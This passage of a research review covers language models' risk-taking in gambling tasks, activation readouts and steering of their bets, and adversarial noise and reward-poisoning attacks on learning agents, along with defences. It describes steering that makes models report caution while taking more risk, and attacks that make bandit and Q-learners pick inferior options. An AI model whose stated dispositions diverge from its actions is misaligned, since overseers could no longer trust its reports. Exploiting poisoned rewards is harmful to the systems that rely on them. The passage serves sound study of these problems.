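People bet about 25% of their points when the boxes were split six to four, and bet more as the odds improved. This resembles the Kelly criterion, which at these payouts gives bets of 20, 40, 60 and 80% as the majority grows from six boxes to nine. The models adjusted their bets much less. Li and colleagues note that weak risk adjustment in people is a marker of several psychiatric conditions, including addiction. But the strategy with the highest expected score always bets 95%, so it does not adjust for risk.

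That strategy works because of the scoring. The game had eight phases of eight rounds, each phase started with 100 points, and the final score was the sum of the phase totals. If each of the eight possible splits comes up once per phase, a player who always backs the majority loses two bets in eight on average. When the player stakes 95% of the points on each bet, six wins and two losses turn 100 points into about 14. But in 9% of phases the player wins all eight bets and finishes with about 20,900, which raises the average to about 2,060. Since the points start afresh in each phase, one phase of eight wins can make up for losing most of the points in the other seven. Anyone betting this way with a single bankroll would soon have almost nothing left, so a high score on this task is not evidence that a model can manage money.

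### Anger and the Iowa task

In an earlier experiment with people, happy players of the Iowa task improved sharply in the early rounds, while sad players improved more gradually. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* They had each model write a short scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion, and kept the scene in the conversation during the game. The models' ratings of the emotion's pleasantness and intensity roughly matched human ratings. This confirms that the models can write and recognise emotional text, but it does not show that they were in any mood.

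The main experiment used the standard $100 and $50 decks and four fairly small models: GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each model played as three kinds of agent. The simplest was given a list of past results, the second also wrote out its reasoning before each choice, and the third kept short notes on strategy. All improved with experience, and the note-keeping agent came closest to the human learning curve. With 18 runs per configuration, none of the emotions significantly changed average long-run performance.

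Some note-keeping agents based on GPT-oss-20b drew mostly from the losing decks in the first 20 rounds. These agents recovered less in the next 20 rounds if the conversation contained an angry scene, which Ho and colleagues interpret as lower sensitivity to penalties. The pattern was weak in Qwen3-4B and significant only in GPT-oss-20b.

The researchers also recorded when an agent first chose the same deck three times in a row, as a sign that it had settled on a strategy. Anger made the simplest agent do this about 11 rounds earlier with Qwen2.5-7B but later with GPT-oss-20b. The Qwen2.5-7B result is too strong to dismiss as chance, even with twelve combinations of model and agent tested. However, settling early did not consistently lead to worse choices later, and someone who planted an upsetting story in an agent's context could not reliably produce a particular effect.

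### Happiness ratings from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* adds happiness ratings to a simpler gambling task. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each played 30 sessions of 90 choices between a guaranteed result and a 50–50 gamble. Every two or three choices, the model rated its happiness from 0 to 100. The comparison group was 747 people from an earlier study.

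GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, and about as often as a player who maximises expected points, who would gamble on 55% of the choices. It could still have gambled on the wrong ones. Fitted loss aversion, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally, fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1. In 30 of the 90 choices, the options were zero points or a gamble with a possible loss. Eighteen of these gambles were favourable, three were neutral and nine were unfavourable. A player with a loss aversion of 0.57 would accept at least 27 of them, including six that lose points on average.

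Such a player would even find the slot machine worth playing, if it otherwise valued money in proportion to the amount, because a one-dollar play would be worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.57 = +0.20 to it. But GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, never went bankrupt at the slot machine with the plain prompt, so a number fitted to one task may not predict play in another.

The happiness ratings followed prediction errors. The researchers modelled each rating as a baseline plus the weighted effects of guaranteed rewards, expected values and prediction errors, with recent events counting more. This equation fitted the ratings better than one based only on the points received. The weight on prediction errors did not differ significantly between people and any of the four language models, although 30 sessions per model may be too few to detect a modest difference.

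All four models, however, reported a higher baseline happiness than people did, and past results affected the ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for longer than they affected people's. A model trained on many descriptions of winning and losing could produce plausible ratings without feeling anything. The study also analysed ratings and choices separately, so it does not show whether a drop in rated happiness changes the next bet, as it would have to if emotion explained loss chasing.

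### Why the slot-machine results look worse

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different standards of comparison. Li and colleagues compared models with people, who still took 38% of their cards from losing decks at the end of the Iowa task. The slot-machine experiment had no human players, so it is unknown whether people would have lost less than the models.

The slot-machine experiment also used different models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the Iowa comparison used the larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest bankruptcy rate at the slot machine, was also unimpressive when Ho and colleagues tested it on the Iowa task. Its scores in rounds 21 to 40 stayed closer to zero than the other models' scores, and it kept reacting to the latest results instead of forming a stable rule.

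A change in general attitude to risk between settings is a less likely explanation. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. But the researchers reset each model's memory between trials, so the results cannot show how a model behaves after a series of losses.

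The existence of a good option probably matters more. An Iowa player has to draw a card every round and makes money by staying with the good decks, so a tendency to keep playing does no harm there, but at the slot machine it is the mistake. A safe option does not prevent that mistake if taking the option ends the game. Lee and colleagues' investment game had such an option, and models without a goal of their own still went bankrupt in 19% of games. In the happiness study, by contrast, play continued whichever option the model chose, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as it should have. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by adding a break-even or profitable button to the slot machine.

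Fixed stakes are another plausible reason. Players cannot choose how much to bet in the Iowa task, so they cannot chase losses by raising the stake. At the slot machine, models tended to go bankrupt more often when they could choose the stake, even when the maximum bet was the same. The Cambridge task lets players choose a stake every round, and most models did well on it. However, the 95% limit and the fresh points in every phase keep players from permanently running out of points, and the published results do not include how bets changed after a loss.

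The Iowa and Cambridge prompts gave the models the goal of maximising their points. In the investment game, Lee and colleagues found that telling models to maximise the reward barely changed the bankruptcy rate, while telling them to choose a target nearly doubled it. Not having a self-chosen target may therefore have helped the models on the psychologists' tasks, but it cannot explain the whole difference, because some models went bankrupt in the investment game without one.

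Training data are the hardest factor to assess. The Iowa task is famous, so a model may have learned from its training data that the decks with the larger wins are the bad ones. Li and colleagues changed the story and the payoffs to keep models from recognising the task, but they kept the four options, the loan of 2,000 and a hint that avoiding the worst chests is enough to win. The results of Ho and colleagues are evidence against simple recall, at least in small models. With the standard payoffs, anyone who knows the task can identify the bad decks after one card from each deck, but the models improved only gradually.

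*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares textbook versions of classic psychology experiments with versions that have the same structure but invented content. The effect of familiarity was different in each of its five experiments, so an estimate from one task can't be assumed to apply to another. Familiarity should also have helped the models at the slot machine, since their training data must include many statements that gamblers lose money to casinos in the long run.

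The evidence best supports a combination of two explanations, stronger models and games in which continuing to play is harmless. The balloon and Columbia tasks could help separate these explanations, because a player who never stops does badly on both tasks. The same models would have to play these two tasks as well as the Iowa task and the slot machine, preferably alongside people.

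## What the models' internal states show about betting

A bet alone does not show why a model placed it, and the model may invent its written explanation afterwards. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the calculations that produced the bet. Slot machines probably affect people through prediction errors, so researchers can look for a similar signal in a language model and then test whether it is related to the betting.

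### Reading and changing activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. One concept usually involves many of these numbers, which makes the list hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, from concrete objects to abstract ideas.

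A linear readout is a weighted sum of activations or features, with the weights chosen to predict something else, such as the size of the next bet. A successful readout shows that the activations contain relevant information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers use steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. They can add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, or remove whatever part of the activations lies along it. For a direction u of length 1, removal replaces the activations h with

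h − (h · u) u

If h is (2, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then h · u is 2, and subtracting 2u from h gives (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u.

### Predicting a bet before the model places it

Lee and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B just before each decision in the slot machine, the investment game and the mystery wheel, which resembled roulette but never showed how often each zone came up. The researchers fitted readouts to 200 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 22 and tested them on games they had not used for fitting. They first subtracted whatever the balance and the round number could predict, because a readout that only detected a nearly empty account would be little evidence about betting.

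At the slot machine, the readouts predicted betting aggression (the share of its balance the model was about to stake) with an R² of 0.167 for Gemma and 0.109 for LLaMA. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Compared with guessing the average, the readouts reduced the typical error by only about 9% and 6%, respectively. Loss chasing was harder to predict than betting aggression in Gemma, with an R² of 0.059, and about equally hard in LLaMA, at 0.106. These results are weak but probably not due to chance, since the readouts beat controls with shuffled labels. The readouts had no predictive power when the program fixed the stake, since there was then nothing to predict.

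Small mistakes in the analysis can make such readouts look far better than they are. One LLaMA readout on the mystery wheel scored 0.779 when the researchers subtracted the effects of balance and round number using all the data, including the games reserved for testing. The score fell to 0.293 when they excluded the test games from this step.

A readout would be useful for monitoring if it added information to the game record. For Gemma at the slot machine, the game record alone gave an R² of 0.140, the features alone gave 0.167, and both together gave 0.205. When the researchers used a fuller game record with 65 variables, adding the features raised R² by 0.044 if the fitting and test data shared no games, but by only 0.002 if they shared no game states. Adding raw activations raised it by 0.059 in both cases. The activations therefore contain some extra information, but anyone monitoring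 a betting agent would learn much of the same from its game record.

The readout rules also did not transfer between games. The features that best predicted loss chasing at the slot machine performed worse than a random baseline on the mystery wheel, and vice versa. Even for betting aggression, LLaMA's readouts for different games shared at most 14% of their features, although Gemma's shared 56–67%.

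In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for a direction, common to all three games, that distinguished games ending in bankruptcy from games the model chose to end. They found one at first, but after they removed the influence of the balance, Gemma's direction performed worse than random directions in all three games. LLaMA's still performed better than random ones, though only barely in the investment game. Much of what looked like a general sign of risk in Gemma may have reflected only a low balance.

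### Making the models bet more or less

For the steering experiments, Lee and colleagues used the models' own bets to build a different kind of direction. They took the quarter of decisions with the highest stakes, relative to what the balance and round predicted, and the quarter with the lowest. The direction was the average activation in the first group minus the average in the second. Adding one unit of this direction, spread over six layers, changed each layer's activations by about 3% of their usual size.

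The table shows the effect on Gemma's stakes at the slot machine, in percentage points of its balance. The second direction comes from the sparse-feature readout, and the third tracks how much money is left.

| Direction | Change per unit added | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the model's own bets | +4.6 | −3.7 |
| Sparse-feature readout of betting | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Remaining balance | +0.7 | +4.6 |

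Adding the direction built from Gemma's bets raised its stakes far more than twenty random directions did, and removing it cut them by more than half. In LLaMA, removing the direction lowered the average stake from 21.1% to 15.9% of the balance, and adding it at high strength raised stakes more than five random directions did. The readout direction had no clear effect on either model, although it came from a rule that predicted the bets.

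Readable information about betting may still influence it. When the researchers fitted the same readout to Gemma's raw activations instead of the sparse features, its direction did change the stakes, which rose from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at +3. They did not compare this version with random directions, but the result suggests that the earlier readout failed to change the stakes because it used sparse features, not because readouts fail in general.

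The direction built from Gemma's bets had a stronger effect after a loss than after a win. This could be a sign of loss chasing, but some difference would appear even without it, because the same dollar increase in a bet is a larger share of a balance that has just shrunk.

To test whether the games shared a mechanism, the researchers applied Gemma's directions from each game to the other games. They fixed ten main tests in advance, predicted each result from the angles between directions, and required eight correct predictions, but got seven. All three failures involved the mystery wheel, where the model already chose to spin 82% of the time, leaving little room for an increase. In LLaMA, the directions from the investment game and the mystery wheel moved behaviour opposite to the intended way, even in their own games.

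Some of the successful predictions are evidence against a general appetite for gambling. The direction that raised Gemma's slot-machine stakes made it choose risky investments less often, and the direction for risky investments lowered its slot-machine stakes. Betting a lot and choosing a risky option seem to depend partly on different things inside the model.

The prompt had a larger effect than most of these interventions. In one comparison, Gemma staked an average of 5.1% of its balance and stopped in 64% of decisions when the prompt did not ask for a goal. When it did, Gemma staked 21.6% and stopped in 6%. Copying the output of layer 22 from the goal prompt into a run without a goal left the stakes close to 5.1%. Changing the instructions would therefore be a more effective way for an attacker to make a model bet more, and it requires no access to the weights.

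### What the first version claimed

The first version of the study, from September 2025, made much stronger claims about LLaMA's internal states. It compared 211 games that ended in bankruptcy with 6,189 that the model chose to end, and found 3,365 features that differed between the two groups. The researchers then replaced these features' values with one group's average to see how the model's behavior changed. They concluded that 361 "safe" features and 80 "risky" ones causally controlled the gambling.

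In risky situations, the safe features raised the stopping rate by 28.4% and lowered the bankruptcy rate by 14.2%, while the risky ones raised the bankruptcy rate by 11.7%. The summary of this analysis instead gives 29.6% as the reduction in bankruptcy from the safe features, but elsewhere in the paper that figure is for the stopping rate in safe situations. In this version, which most news coverage was based on, the conclusion was that AI systems had developed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level".

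The comparison could not support so strong a conclusion, because a game on its way to bankruptcy usually has a low balance and many recent losses. The features that set it apart may represent the state of the game rather than a tendency to gamble. The measured effects may also be overstated. If the same trials were used both to select the 441 features and to measure their average effect, features that scored well by chance would raise the average, much as maximisation bias inflates value estimates in Q-learning.

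The November 2026 revision calls the readout evidence correlational and uses "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour. It no longer claims to have found addiction mechanisms or a circuit that controls betting. Its narrower causal claim is that a direction built from each model's own bets changes how much that model stakes. The new experiments don't repeat the old ones exactly, so the 441 features may still have had some effect.

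### Steering what models do and what they report

Kocielnik and colleagues compared directions in the internal states of four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some directions came from the model's own choices in the balloon and card tasks, some from instructions to take or avoid risk in a task, and others from descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles. The researchers measured behaviour with the balloon and card tasks and self-report with two questionnaires, one about general personality and one about willingness to take specific risks.

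The table gives the median effects, measured against the typical variation among random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it was above 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 or 33.4, depending on the questionnaire |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
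| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

A direction that made a model describe itself as a risk-taker did not make it take more risks. Directions derived from the model's own choices strongly changed its behaviour but barely changed how it described itself. They kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other task, which is further evidence against a general appetite for risk.

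Task instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible encourages both risk and large numbers. When the researchers removed such cues and other shortcuts, the task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, while the directions from the model's own choices kept 74%. The same problem could affect the slot-machine study. A direction that separates high bets from low ones may partly represent a preference for writing larger numbers, and testing random directions can't rule this out.

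Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that changes behaviour with the reverse of one that changes self-report. Behaviour and self-report moved opposite ways in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. So a person with access to the activations could make a model report more caution while it takes more risk. The tests covered single decisions, not long betting sessions, but they are a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire to decide whether an agent can safely handle money.

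### Prediction errors inside a language model

The best-known evidence for prediction errors in language models comes from tasks without gambling, and none of these betting experiments looked for them. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, which had not been trained specifically for reinforcement learning. In the first task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two situations, then chose again and received a reward. The first choice never earned a reward directly, so the model had to connect it with the later reward.

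The language model often learned the best choices over 30 attempts. A Q-learning model described those choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards. The researchers then searched the sparse-autoencoder features from all 80 layers for one that followed the temporal-difference error, the prediction error that also takes expected future rewards into account. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with this error, or about a third of the variation. The highest of many correlations will partly reflect luck, but switching this feature off made the language model perform worse and behave less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature in that layer least related to the error did not make it behave less like a Q-learner.

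The result is limited because the researchers tested one large model and trained a separate set of autoencoders for each task. An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama performed at about chance on the first task, so the result does not show that small models, like those in the betting experiments, have the same signal.

*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that a single simplified layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can perform a temporal-difference update and can repeat it many times by writing out intermediate results. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as part of a wider body of theory that treats a transformer's processing of its input as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The proof covers only what such a network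 can do with suitably formatted input, so it does not show what a commercial language model does in a casino game.

Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. The network stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to decide. This matched neither standard methods that learn values from rewards nor standard planning with a model of the environment. A network can therefore learn from rewards in its context without using an ordinary temporal-difference rule.

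Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in models solving mathematics problems. They estimated the chance of a correct answer after each paragraph by having the model finish the solution several times from that point. A paragraph that raises the chance from 40% to 90% has a prediction error of +0.5. The researchers could predict these errors from a small set of activations, which they named "dopamine neurons" by analogy with the brain. They could predict the chance of success itself from another small set, the "value neurons".

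Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a model to zero reduced its score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons overlap with unusually large activations, and removing those might disrupt a model for other reasons.

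They also used the dopamine neurons to guide a search. The model wrote four candidates for each next step, and a program kept the one with the highest predicted error. The average score across three models rose to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, which also played the slot machine. Its activations therefore contain some information about unexpected progress in mathematics, but nobody appears to have checked whether the same neurons respond to wins and losses in a game.

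### Why a prediction error need not motivate anything

Finding a prediction-error signal inside an agent does not show whether the agent seeks those errors. The money learner and the surprise learner calculated the same errors at the slot machine, but only the surprise learner kept playing, because its reward was the size of the error.

In one of Demircan and colleagues' experiments, Llama read a record of another agent moving through a grid and predicted its next moves. Some of Llama's features tracked that agent's prediction errors, and switching them off made Llama's predictions worse, even though Llama was not collecting the rewards. A model that reads about a gambler may likewise represent the gambler's disappointment without having any tendency to try to win the money back itself.

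The other experiment had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of names produced by a random walk through a network of 15 connected points and predicted which name came next. One feature correlated at 0.60 with a temporal-difference error about which points the walk would visit later. Switching it off reduced prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The feature helped the model learn the structure of the network, which explains its role much more simply than an attraction to surprise would.

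In the mathematics study, the errors guided the choice of each next step only because the researchers' search program selected the candidate with the highest value. Without that program, the neurons might still influence what the model writes, but this would not mean that the model writes in order to activate them. Training could create such a tendency. For example, a language model rewarded for surprising answers can learn to produce them. The tendency would then come from the training reward rather than from the mere presence of an error signal.

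Prediction errors also have less lasting effects in a language model than in an animal. In the standard account of dopamine, an error changes the value the animal assigns to an action, and that change remains the next time the animal faces the same choice. A language model playing a slot machine does not carry such a change from one game to the next.

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether prediction errors attract a model. Such a test would offer the model two machines with the same expected loss. For each dollar staked, one would always return 90 cents, and the other would pay three dollars on 30% of plays. If prediction errors attract the model, it should prefer the variable machine even after learning the odds, and this preference should weaken when researchers switch off the features that represent the errors. The preference alone would not be enough evidence, because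 a model trying to reach a target of $200 would also need the variable machine.

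## Noise and false rewards aimed at learning agents

So far, the noisy televisions have been test objects that researchers built or accidental features of a game. An opponent could also install one on purpose, or attack an agent that learns from rewards more directly by falsifying the rewards.

### What an attacker can change

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, list the parts of a reinforcement-learning system that an attacker can reach. The attacker may alter what the agent observes, how the environment responds to its actions, or the reward it receives. With a self-driving car, an attacker could blind a camera with a laser, move obstacles on the road, or, if the car earns reward for approaching its destination, fake its satellite signals. The attacker may also target the agent's stored experience or its motors.

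An attack during training can change what the agent learns, whereas an attack after training only affects what it does at the time. The attacker may want to delay the agent, distract it, or make it adopt a particular behaviour. Behzadan and Munir classify preventing an agent from learning as an attack on its availability, the same category as knocking a website offline.

An attacker can make an environment unpredictable by altering only the agent's observations or the environment's responses. A curious agent computes part of its reward from these, so the attacker can influence the reward without access to the reward signal or the agent's value estimates.

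### When noise outbids the task

Suppose an agent can earn a task reward R every n steps, or it can watch a noise source with entropy H. By the entropy argument, even a perfect forward model leaves an average surprise of H per step. If the agent multiplies surprise by a weight w, and everything else around it has become familiar, the noise outbids the task when

w × H > R / n

A delivery robot that earns 1 per delivery and needs 50 steps for each earns 0.02 per step. If w is 0.01, the noise needs an entropy above 2 nats. A screen that shows eight equally likely images has 2.08 nats, which is just enough. If the designer makes deliveries ten times as valuable, the attacker needs 20 nats, or about 485 million equally likely images, and 29 random black-or-white pixels are enough to produce that. The number of pixels needed grows only in proportion to the task reward.

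For an agent that discounts the future by γ per step, the condition becomes w × H > (1 − γ) × V, where V is the value of the best alternative. A far-sighted agent (γ close to 1) with only one prize to collect is therefore easy to hold. An agent that has not yet found any task reward is even easier to hold, because its estimate of V is close to zero.

The noise also has to depend on where the agent is or what it does. If every place is equally noisy, every action gets the same bonus and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Rewards designed to ignore noise also break the condition, because they give little or no bonus for H as long as it is identified as noise.

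An agent can prefer noise to learning even when it has no task. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a time the agent cannot predict, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. Play keeps the display on but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. The display shows random colours whose odds the agent already knows, so it has nothing to learn from them. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent rewarded for surprise does best by choosing play, for every discount factor below 1. An agent rewarded for its influence over future observations also does best with play, because its buttons change the digits on the display. An attacker could keep that second kind of agent occupied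 with a device that responds to its actions, without using any randomness.

These proofs concern the behaviour that earns the most reward, which an agent in training may not find.

One defence is to reduce w over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this option and warns that some curiosity rewards may not shrink by themselves as the agent learns. However, unless w falls to zero, an attacker can offset the reduction by adding pixels. A cap on the bonus per step is harder to get around. If the robot's weighted bonus can never exceed 0.019, watching a screen can't earn it more than making deliveries, but the cap also limits its reward for real discoveries.

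*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the weight on the curiosity reward automatically, lowering it when exploration is unnecessary and raising it when the agent needs to explore. The method was designed for easy tasks where curiosity distracts agents, not for defending against an adversary. It would probably help least before the agent has found the task reward, when the agent most needs curiosity.

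### Curious agents that defend a network

Computer security is a plausible setting for such an attack because each side's moves change what the other side sees. Foley and Highnam (2024), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, trained curious agents to defend a simulated network of 13 computers. Each turn, the defender received four bits about every computer, showing whether the attacker had scanned it or broken in and what access the attacker had. The defender could then inspect a computer, stop malicious processes on it, restore it to an earlier state or set up decoys.

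The researchers used the curiosity reward that Pathak and colleagues built on inverse-dynamics features. They trained a separate agent against each of two attackers, and a controller that chose between the agents on every turn. The system won a public competition. Curiosity improved one agent's reward "by nearly double". The game gives only penalties, so this presumably means the penalties fell by about half.

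An attacker could try to keep such a defender's curiosity high by acting unpredictably. Random scans might not be enough, because inverse-dynamics features tend to leave out changes unrelated to the agent's actions. An attacker who responded randomly to each of the defender's moves would be more like the television with a remote control.

Foley and Highnam say that curiosity helped their agents cope with randomness in the attackers' behaviour, but they did not test whether an attacker could exploit that curiosity. The game's penalties would limit the damage. The defender loses ten points for each turn the main server is disrupted, so a distraction that led to disruption would have to give the defender more than that in curiosity reward. The attacker would also have to act while the defender was still learning.

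As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment in which an adversary deliberately places noise to hold a curious agent's attention. In existing studies, the experimenters place the noise themselves. In *CIG* (2026), for example, the floor of a grid world changes to new random colours whenever the agent uses its "drop" action. An adversary might build the same trap, but would also have to choose where to put it, pay for it and perhaps disguise it. Nobody has measured how long such an attacker could delay an agent, or how much it would cost.

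The closest published work uses decoys, which are fake targets that resemble something valuable. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) added decoys to a simulated network and let several learning algorithms attack it. The attackers wasted actions on the decoys, and one type of attacker never gained full control of the network when the decoys were there from the start. Because decoys attract attackers by looking valuable, these results don't show whether unpredictability alone would keep them occupied.

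### False rewards for bandit learners

The evidence on false rewards is much stronger. The simplest agent attacked this way is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and receives only the reward for the option it chose. Websites use these algorithms to select news articles and advertisements.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sees each choice and can alter the reward before it reaches the learner. To make the learner choose an inferior option nearly every time, the attacker lowers the rewards of the better options until the inferior one looks best. This deliberately produces the hot stove effect. The learner then seldom tries the better options, so the attacker seldom has to alter a reward.

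A good learner checks its alternatives less and less often, so the total size of the lies grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. That logarithm rises by only 75% between ten thousand and ten million rounds. Raising the inferior option's rewards instead would require a far larger total, because the attacker would have to lie in almost every round.

Jun and colleagues simulated two options whose average rewards differed by 0.1. The attack increased the number of rounds in which the learner chose the worse option from 6 to 9,994 out of 10,000. A second common algorithm, which favours options it has tried less often, chose the worse option in 156 of ten million rounds without the attack and in all but two with it.

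*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) showed that an attacker can manipulate UCB with smaller changes to rewards than earlier attacks needed. The total change grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the paper proved that an attacker can hardly do better. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) found that even algorithms designed for rewards chosen by an opponent are vulnerable.

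*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) develops a defence for learners that know an upper limit C on the total amount by which an attacker can alter rewards. After N tries of an option, the attacker can have shifted its average reward by at most C/N, so the learner adds this margin to the usual statistical uncertainty before discarding any option. If C is 10, the margin is 0.1 after 100 tries and 0.01 after 1,000.

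The defence keeps the extra loss proportional to C times the number of options, and Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss of smaller order. A learner that does not know C does worse. One of their algorithms for this case can lose in every round, on average, when the lies total about the square root of the number of rounds.

Efficient learners can also be attacked with less corruption. Wang and colleagues build on an earlier result that an attacker can ruin a learner with a total amount of corruption about as large as the learner's total loss in normal operation. An efficient learner rarely tries bad options, so the attacker rarely needs to falsify a reward.

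### False rewards in longer tasks

Some agents take their rewards from people's reactions, which people can fake. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, mention Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users quickly taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks. But they study an attacker who knows the environment and can read a Q-learning agent's value table.

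If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, a lie on every step shifts a value estimate by up to Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which adds up to Δ / (1 − γ). The attacker can lower the estimate for the best action by this amount and raise that of a worse one by the same amount. The attack must therefore fail in the long run if

Δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2

where the gap is the smallest difference in true value between the best action and the next best in any situation. With γ = 0.9, lies smaller than a twentieth of the gap are harmless in the end, provided that the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks suitably. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers defend agents by making the gap large.

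They tested attacks in a row of five positions with a goal at one end, where the attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall at the other end. One attack ignored what the agent had learned and changed rewards by up to 0.2. It left the agent's estimates at odds with the attacker's aim for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With an attack that adapted to those estimates and changed rewards by up to 1, this fell to about 30 steps. Part of the difference comes from the larger changes, and adapting brought no advantage when the limit was 0.1. But when both kinds of attack had a high limit, the adaptive ones were much faster, and their advantage grew as the row got longer.

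A defender who knows how an attacker works can use the false rewards to infer what the true ones might be. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker made the smallest change that would make the desired behaviour look best. Their agent chooses the behaviour that does best in the worst case across the true rewards consistent with that assumption. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, consider an attacker that also learns and changes tactics. Their defender eventually does nearly as well as it would have done using the best fixed setting of its defence throughout. Defences that ignored the structure of the attack could keep falling behind at a steady rate.

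Some environments need no special defence. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, derived a test for whether an attacker could make all other actions look worse while leaving the rewards for the attacker's preferred behaviour unchanged. This can be impossible when the learner describes actions by shared features, because falsifying the reward for one action also changes the learner's estimates for similar ones. The attacker then has to keep falsifying rewards for as long as training continues, even against an ordinary learner.

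The researchers applied the test to simplified models of three control tasks. Attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the environments that the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88–95% of those it classed as robust. The guarantee covers only the simplified models, so it may not hold for the original tasks.

Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, studied a cruder attacker who knows nothing about the agent. Agents learned to reach goals in 50 random grids of 20 by 20 cells. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker began to reverse the sign of the goal reward with a fixed probability. At 30%, performance fell sharply for all agents. Agents that usually took the action that looked best, but occasionally explored, then recovered part of their performance, while an agent that never explored did not. Above 40%, the agents failed at every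 exploration rate.

According to Majadas and colleagues, agents with low exploration rates are resilient because they reach the goal more often, so they still collect more positive rewards than negative ones. The agents' constant learning rate of 0.125 can explain why they fail before the attacker reverses half of the rewards. A goal worth 1 still averages 0.2 when 40% of its rewards are negative, so an agent with accurate averages would continue to seek it. At a learning rate of 0.125, however, the estimate for the final step fluctuates around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so it often drops below zero. The agent then avoids the goal and gets few chances to correct the estimate.

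*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a training method for agents that learn from recorded data. It guarantees a minimum reward as long as the attacker has altered no more than a certain amount of the data. The method adds random noise during training, which lowered the average reward in a simulated running task from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on the amount of noise.

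### Agents that have stopped learning

These attacks do not work on an agent that has frozen weights and computes no intrinsic reward. Its actions depend only on its inputs and weights. Watching noise gives it no reward, and a false reward cannot change its weights to make an action more likely next time.

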